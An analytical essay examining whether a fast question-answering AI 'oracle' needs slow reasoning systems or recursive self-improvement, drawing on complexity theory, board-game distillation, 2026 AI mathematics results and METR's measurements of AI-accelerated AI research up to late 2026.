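Dividing a question among copies of an AI helps only when the parts are independent. If a health ministry wants to compare 300 ways of reducing malaria, each copy can assess one. But a mathematician sometimes thinks of the right approach only after seeing why the obvious one fails, and two colleagues couldn't do those stages at the same time.

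### What one pass through the model can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions and then does a small calculation of its own. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of this per token, however hard the question is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that, according to essentially all known results, the problems transformers can solve without writing out their reasoning fall within a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a reasonable number of simple components, including ones that take a majority vote of their inputs. The class is surprisingly broad and includes sorting a list and multiplying two very long numbers.

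In a shell game with five cups, someone hides a ball under one cup and then swaps pairs of cups many times. The ball's final position depends on all the swaps in order. A transformer can follow a limited number of swaps in one pass, but under the standard assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed transformer can follow arbitrarily many. The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap.

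Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this kind of writing helps. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the gain depends on the number of intermediate steps, and transformers that take a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

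*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* sets out the stages in between, for slightly idealised models and an input of length *n*. If the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the model can solve every problem that takes linear time, but none that needs more than quadratic time. With no limit on its reasoning, a transformer can compute anything a computer can.

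An oracle that must answer within three seconds can generate about 960 tokens, however long the question is. This keeps it in the complexity class TC⁰, because 960 passes through 100 layers give a fixed depth of 96,000 layers. In practice, a model can compute far more with 96,000 layers than with 100, so even a few hundred tokens of reasoning help. The theorems also concern what a model could compute with some choice of weights, and training may not find those weights.

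### Questions that stay slow for any method

A better design than the transformer would not remove the problem. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 and others later sharpened, shows that computers can always solve more problems if they have more time. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in *n*² steps. For an input of 1,000 symbols, *n*³ is a billion and *n*² is a million.

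The proof is the halting-problem argument with a time limit added. The task is to run a program on its own text, of length *n*, for slightly fewer than *n*³ steps and then give the opposite of the program's answer. A computer can do this in about *n*³ steps. Suppose a program could do it in *n*² steps. If it were given its own text, with enough meaningless comments added to make *n* large, it would finish before the cut-off and so would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

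This applies to every fixed method, including a neural network, however much its developers trained it, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The proof uses an artificial problem, but the theorem has consequences for more natural ones. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes exponential time. Combined with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, this means that no transformer can play perfectly on every size of board if the length of its reasoning grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

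Until recently, many claims that a problem is slow to solve relied instead on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false.

The refutation did not make practical 3-SAT problems quick to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes anything that could fit in a computer's memory. Theorems about growth rates are therefore little help in predicting whether a particular question will take three seconds. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some questions will always be slow to answer, but it doesn't show that a ministry's question about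 malaria is one of them.

The theorem also doesn't rule out fast answers to questions of limited length, because someone could work out the answers in advance and store them in a table. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions of 1,000 bits, so a complete table is impossible, but nobody needs most of the answers. Training can achieve something similar without a table, because a model can learn patterns that also apply to questions it has not seen.

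### Paying for the answer in advance

Board games provide the cleanest measurements of how far training can replace thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many systems to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The systems followed the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. With ten times as much training compute, a system could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, down to the point where it no longer searched ahead at all.

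Jones was surprised that training compute and inference compute could be exchanged so simply, because he had thought inference compute was much cheaper. His explanation was that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

If the same rate held for language models, cutting the time for an answer from one hour to four seconds would take roughly 300 times as much training compute. Developers would reach that in about two and a half years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimated. But nobody has shown that a rate found in a small board game applies to questions about medicine or physics, so the calculation only gives a sense of scale.

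The Go program AlphaGo Zero played well without any search, but much better with it. Strength in Go is often measured in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. When its trained network chose each move in one pass, without search, it was rated 3,055.

Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, though the formula is unreliable for such a large gap. The network's rating of 3,055 is still strong. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. The network could play immediately, without search, at about a professional's level, and a few seconds of search made it far stronger than any person.

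Five seconds was enough for AlphaGo Zero because a computer can examine Go positions quickly. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations. A narrow oracle can therefore be fast and superhuman if its subject has exact rules that take little computation to simulate. A language model that reasons about a disease has about 960 tokens to work with and no such simulator.

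The search also helped train the network. Training adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had chosen, so it learned to immediately suggest moves that had previously taken 0.4 seconds to find. This is a form of distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tried large-scale distillation in chess. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, estimate the value of every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of work for one copy of Stockfish. The researchers then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates directly from the position.

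The resulting model reached grandmaster level without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues ruled out memorisation and concluded that the network had learned an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the model's rating as 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. It also cites an April 2026 list of chess engines that rates Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, which also searches, at 3,444. The two sets of ratings come from different pools of players, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the programs that search are clearly stronger.

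A better training method can narrow such a gap without slowing the answers. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeated the experiment with the same model sizes but changed how the training program represented Stockfish's estimates. The largest model still did no search, but on 10,000 chess puzzles it came close to AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move.

A distilled model is less dependable on questions unlike those it learned from. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a model that plays without search on unusual positions and on a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. The model kept to the rules and adapted its strategy to some extent, but it was weaker than programs that search. A search program can work out an unfamiliar position from the rules, while a network that answers in one pass relies on how closely the position resembles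 what it has learned.

### What longer reasoning adds

Many developers let users choose how long a language model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, has three settings. They change how much the model writes and leave its weights alone. OpenAI's scores for the model without outside tools, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
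|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 80% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) | 5% | 9% | 15% |

Newer models do much better on the harder tests, but the differences between the rows still show where longer reasoning helps. It helped most in competition mathematics, where the question contains everything needed for the answer and the difficulty is in working through the steps. It added only four points on MMLU, where many questions test whether the model knows a fact. On Humanity's Last Exam the score tripled, but the model still got most questions wrong, partly because reasoning can't supply specialist knowledge the model never learned.

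At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same family, wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would need about a minute to write that much, so with a three-second limit it would have to work closer to low effort.

Extra attempts can also raise a score, but they take much more compute and time. In December 2024 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on abstract visual puzzles, tried an early version of OpenAI's o3 model in two configurations. With six attempts per puzzle, the model solved 75.7% and took about 1.3 minutes on each, already too long for an answer needed within seconds. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% and took about 13.8 minutes on each. The larger configuration roughly halved the number of wrong answers but used about 170 times as much compute.

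People already know the answers to the questions in these tests, so previously unsolved problems are better evidence of whether an oracle can beat what people can find for themselves.

### How long the mathematics of 2026 took

The most detailed figures are for the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do. About 10,000 AI agents worked at the same time, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

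That comes to about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 tokens a second. At that rate, each agent would have written about 120 tokens in its first three seconds. OpenAI would have needed about 135 million copies of the model to write 130 billion tokens in three seconds at the maximum speed calculated above. No copy could have built on another's finished work, because all the copies would have finished at the same time.

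The agents did depend on one another's work. A group of nearly 100 had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. Later the researchers used an AI coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. So a large part of the 88 hours went on steps that could not begin until earlier ones had succeeded.

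Hardly anyone could afford this for an everyday question. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

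Other results took far fewer agents but still many hours. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture says that a certain infinite set of points, the zeros that determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. In its first session, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. An employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The two sessions took 31 million output tokens.

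The same model had failed with a shallower search and succeeded with a deeper one. One such success is weak evidence about how often more effort helps, and the employee's encouragement may also have contributed. But Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* gives a good idea of what the extra time was for. It covers a run of 3 hours and 34 minutes in which one subagent sent 54 messages. The subagent was told to develop a particular idea, found that it led nowhere, and then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested. Running more copies for three seconds each would not have produced that sequence of steps.

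In October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open math problems, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute per result, which it very roughly converts to between 1 million and 20 million tokens.

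OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. So it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried. A few hours was enough to solve some important open problems, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

For some of the best-known results, developers have published how much output the model produced but not how long it took. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently of OpenAI, states that Claude found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Writing those tokens in a single sequence would have taken the 200-billion-parameter model at least 12 hours. Several agents working together would have needed less time.

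The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude took weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though much of that may not have been computing time. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a timeline by Alpöge that begins with a related result on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

The finished proof would also be much too long for a three-second reply. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. At ten tokens a line, the 200-billion-parameter model would need six days just to write it out. An oracle could say within a second that the hypothesis is true, but it would have to refer the user to an existing proof.

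### When a slow system has to come first

The answer to a question is often short once somebody has done the work. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that a single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure is enough to disprove it. Before anyone had found such a space, a fast model could only have guessed whether one existed, but a model that can look up the papers can now answer correctly in seconds.

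An oracle can therefore give very good fast answers when the knowledge already exists, even if it is scattered across more books than any person could read. A doctor could give the oracle a patient's complete records and several hundred pages of research, and it could quickly read them all before writing a short reply. It might notice a connection that no specialist had made, if finding it took only a few steps of reasoning.

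The oracle can also answer new questions well if its developers have trained it on enough good answers to similar ones. Most of the positions that Ruoss and colleagues' chess model faced were not in its training data, yet it played like a grandmaster. The oracle loses less by skipping the calculation when a new question is closer to its training examples.

When an answer depends on a long chain of new reasoning, a slow system has to work it out first. If a hospital needs the answer to only one question, it can store that answer for the fast oracle to repeat. Distillation, which trains the fast oracle on the slow system's outputs, is worth the effort when many people will ask different questions of the same type, because it transfers the slow system's skill as well as its conclusions.

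Training a fast model on a slow model's worked answers can be expensive. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a million worked answers would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Stockfish's estimates were much cheaper because each took a fraction of a second. Developers would also need a way to remove wrong answers, or the fast model would learn the slow model's mistakes.

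A practical oracle would probably combine a fast system with a slow one. The slow system could work overnight on questions that a hospital or ministry seemed likely to ask and save its findings for the fast one. For unexpected questions, the fast system could give a provisional answer in three seconds and estimate how long a better one would take. If a new disease appeared, the first reply might be little better than a specialist's first impression, but the reply a day later could be very good.

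Requiring fast answers therefore makes a highly capable slow system more important. It also involves some bootstrapping, because distillation uses one AI system's output to make another. A developer who refused all bootstrapping would have to train the fast oracle only on answers that people had worked out, which would make it hard for the oracle to beat those people on questions that take them months. But distillation doesn't require the AI to do any AI research. For example, Stockfish supplied 15.3 billion answers to chess questions, and people designed the model that learned from them.

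## How were the strongest systems of 2026 built, and how much of the work did AI do?

Since 2020, developers have built a series of increasingly strong question-answering systems. How they built them is the closest thing to a test of whether an oracle needs recursive self-improvement. The results become harder to interpret over time because the systems also got better at helping people build their successors.

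### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 before it, and much the same design. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed

6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

People chose the design, wrote the code and collected the text. The closest thing to help from AI was a simple classifier that threw out low-quality web pages.

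GPT-3 was a poor oracle. It scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. Much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 65 times GPT-3's. Researchers had also learned to use compute more efficiently. In 2022 DeepMind showed that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on far more text, could beat a model four times its size that used about the same training compute.

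AI played a small part in GPT-4's training. OpenAI paid people to rank sample answers, trained a second model to predict their rankings, and used that model to score answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had GPT-4 itself judge whether some answers refused harmful requests properly. On the strictest definition, this is bootstrapping. But people made every research decision, and AI gave them little help with the code. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Coding assistants at that time mostly completed a line or a function that a programmer had started.

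### The reasoning models

The next large gain came from having models write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, works this way. It solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model.

OpenAI said that o1 had learned this through reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using problems whose answers a program could check, and the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek gave this version, R1-Zero, no examples of human reasoning.

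Unlike GPT-3, the reasoning models depended on bootstrapping, because they learned from their own successful attempts. But people still chose the problems, the checking rules and the learning algorithm. R1-Zero got better at mathematics, but it did no research into its own training methods.

Developers continued in this direction through 2025 and 2026, using more compute and more kinds of problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Over the same period, AI went from suggesting lines of code to writing most of the code, which makes the causes of the later gains much harder to separate.

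### METR's time horizon

The most useful measure across these generations comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Given a task that takes a person an hour, a model with a one-hour horizon may finish in five minutes or fail.

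METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the time a person needs and *b* measures how steeply success falls, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR tested in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. It had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which makes *b* roughly 1. On a two-hour task it would have succeeded about a third of the time.

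| Model | Released | Time horizon | Main sources of the gain | AI's part in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds | More weights and text | Almost none |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | More compute, human feedback | Scoring some training answers |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | 39 minutes | Reinforcement learning | Producing the reasoning it trained on |
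| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | More reinforcement learning | The same, and some coding |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | More reinforcement learning | The same, and much of the code |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | All of these, and faster research | Most of the code and some whole experiments |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR paper's co-authors. The latest figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

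Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than that. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures were measured on different tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and so were no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models. The 27-hour figure depends on newer, harder tasks.

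A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated that rate in early 2026, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which had started as a small part of training and could therefore grow much faster than total compute. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the budget. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, possibly because AI was speeding up research by then or because reinforcement learning still had room to grow. The trend alone doesn't show which.

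The horizon also measures performance on tasks with checkable answers, the kind that reinforcement learning improves most. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing an AI company's next research direction is much more like these tasks than like a coding test.

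### Did AI help the programmers of 2025?

If AI had been speeding up its own development by early 2025, it should have made good programmers faster. METR tested whether it did in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

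The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The blogger cocoaphony (2025), in *AI makes them slower*, thought the gap between felt and measured speed was the real finding, and recognised it from personal experience.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) offers one reason for the disappointing result. Code from AI agents often passed a project's automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so a developer still had to clean up or rewrite it.

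The trial is good evidence about those developers, but they were not AI researchers. A researcher writing a short script for an experiment needs less polished code than the maintainer of a million-line project, and may have gained something from AI. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was greatly accelerating AI development when the first reasoning models appeared.

METR started a larger trial later in 2025, and its preliminary results suggested a speedup instead. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. The people with the most to gain from AI were dropping out, which probably made it look less helpful than it was. METR had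 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once. It judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much.

As randomised trials have become impractical, researchers have relied more on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of 3. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing things that were not worth the effort before. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest estimates. They know better than most how badly developers misjudged their own speed in 2025, so their answers are a reason to treat the higher estimates with caution.

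### Code, tasks and the speed of research

The share of code written by AI gets the most attention of the figures AI companies give for how much AI contributes to their work. Anthropic's share was above 80% in May 2026, and Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: three to write code, four to run experiments, and three to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take seven weeks, so research would go about 1.4 times as fast. An AI that wrote no code could also speed up progress a great deal by suggesting a training method that needed half the compute.

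Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to calculate one quantity from the other. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, researchers shift their time towards whatever AI has made cheaper, and their overall productivity rises by a factor of

*U* = 8^β,

where β is the share of their time that they used to spend on coding. If they spent half their time on it, they would now be 2.8 times as productive, and if they spent a third, exactly twice. Kwa's fuller model has another parameter for how easily coding can replace other work, and METR (2026) notes that the answer hardly depends on it when the increase in code is close to eightfold.

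Kwa presented this as his own view, and some of his colleagues disagreed. The calculation assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be in the same role. One commenter said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often, in which case much of the extra code has added little value. A more productive researcher also still has to wait for experiments to run.

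Task success rates measure how often AI can finish a job, but not how much the job matters or how long people spend checking the work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

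These figures look modest beside METR's 27 hours. If agents complete a little under half of the two-to-four-hour jobs that OpenAI's researchers give them, their time horizon on that work is around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task times. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Real research tasks also come with vague instructions and unwritten assumptions that tests leave out. OpenAI's figure is more relevant for judging how much of the work AI does inside a company.

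However, researchers choose which work to give agents, and those choices may have changed over time. The rise from 23% to 46% could understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, or overstate it if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

OpenAI has also reported how much AI its staff use. In September, its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its overall pace of research had risen less than its measures of activity. By November, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

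Another METR test measured more directly whether agents make research progress. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. METR gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. The models made only small contributions. The code was already highly optimised, which made the test hard, but much of AI research also consists of finding further improvements to well-explored methods.

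### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate so far of the speed of research itself. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

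The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the fullest account of the numbers, reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make in one year the progress that had previously taken nearly two.

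METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. One such factor may be that progress temporarily became easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the speed-up to gains from reinforcement learning, which human researchers would eventually have achieved too.

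Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the data, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

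Mythos, the line of models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was a big step up from the Opus models before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

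Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic's published account in August had been more cautious, putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that account had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

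A doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate for one company's progress on well-specified tasks, but it does not estimate how much research AI can do autonomously. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

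### How much help it takes to double the pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains in three steps why a company whose progress has doubled must be getting much more than twice as much work out of its researchers.

Better models come from more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still supplies one, methods have to supply three, so research into methods must go three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the progress to begin with, that research would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

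Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × experimental compute).

Tripling the rate without extra compute would take nine times as much labour, and doubling it would take four.

The last step accounts for discoveries getting harder to make. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need even more help to keep the same pace. Cotra's rough final estimate is that AI's help was equivalent to making Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, which she notes is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported informally.

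The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and equally reasonable assumptions would give four or twenty. Staff estimates have a poor record too. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A year before Cotra wrote, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic had reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread that the LessWrong user wunan quoted. But METR dates most of AI's contribution to after that. The change over time may be more informative than either number, since people who consistently exaggerate can still notice a large improvement.

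The reasoning explains how such different figures can all be roughly right. The same company could have AI writing more than 80% of its code, agents that finish half of their short research tasks, researchers who feel they work ten times as fast, and models that improve at twice the old rate.

### Where the human-built record ends

The reasoning models of early 2025 were probably the last systems that people built with only minor help from AI. They learned from their own answers, but people did the research, and METR's trial suggests that the coding tools of the time gave experienced programmers little or no advantage. One could extend the period to about October 2025, when METR's baseline ends. By spring 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and had begun to run experiments there.

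The models of early 2025 were already useful oracles. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 78%, while experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects scored about 70%. Even GPT-4 could beat professionals at some kinds of question. In a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only ordinary reference works. The cases were tidy, prepared summaries, and diagnosing from those is much easier than examining a patient.

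These systems met the weaker version of what people want from an oracle, since they could beat most experts who had only a few seconds, and sometimes experts who had longer. They did not meet the stronger version, which is to match months of an expert's work. A model with a time horizon of an hour seldom does that. The systems that have done it, at least in mathematics, arrived in the second half of 2026, when AI was already doing much of the work of building them.

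The record shows that people can build a good general oracle without AI doing the research, but there is no direct evidence that they can build one strong enough to replace months of expert work. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference AI made. If Anthropic's progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace and AI supplied 80% of the increase, it would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. That year's progress would then have taken about 19 months instead of 12.

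On those figures, AI saved Anthropic about seven months. If the true pace was 2.8 times the earlier one, the top of METR's interval, AI saved about a year. Both estimates assume that people would have kept finding improvements at the earlier rate, with the same growth in staff and compute, which nobody can check. They also cover only the kinds of task that benchmarks measure. Still, a saving of about a year suggests that AI was a very good assistant, not that people would have been unable to go on without it.

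This argument is stronger for 2026 than it will be for later years. As AI does more of the research, its makers will have less recent experience of working without it, so estimates of what they could have done alone will be less reliable.

### Has the takeoff been rapid?

Nothing up to December 2026 amounts to a rapid takeoff, which would take days to months. By then, GPT-4 had been out for more than three and a half years. Progress has been quickest in mathematics, but even there Bostrom would call the pace moderate. It took 26 months to get from o1's results in a high-school competition, in September 2024, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026.

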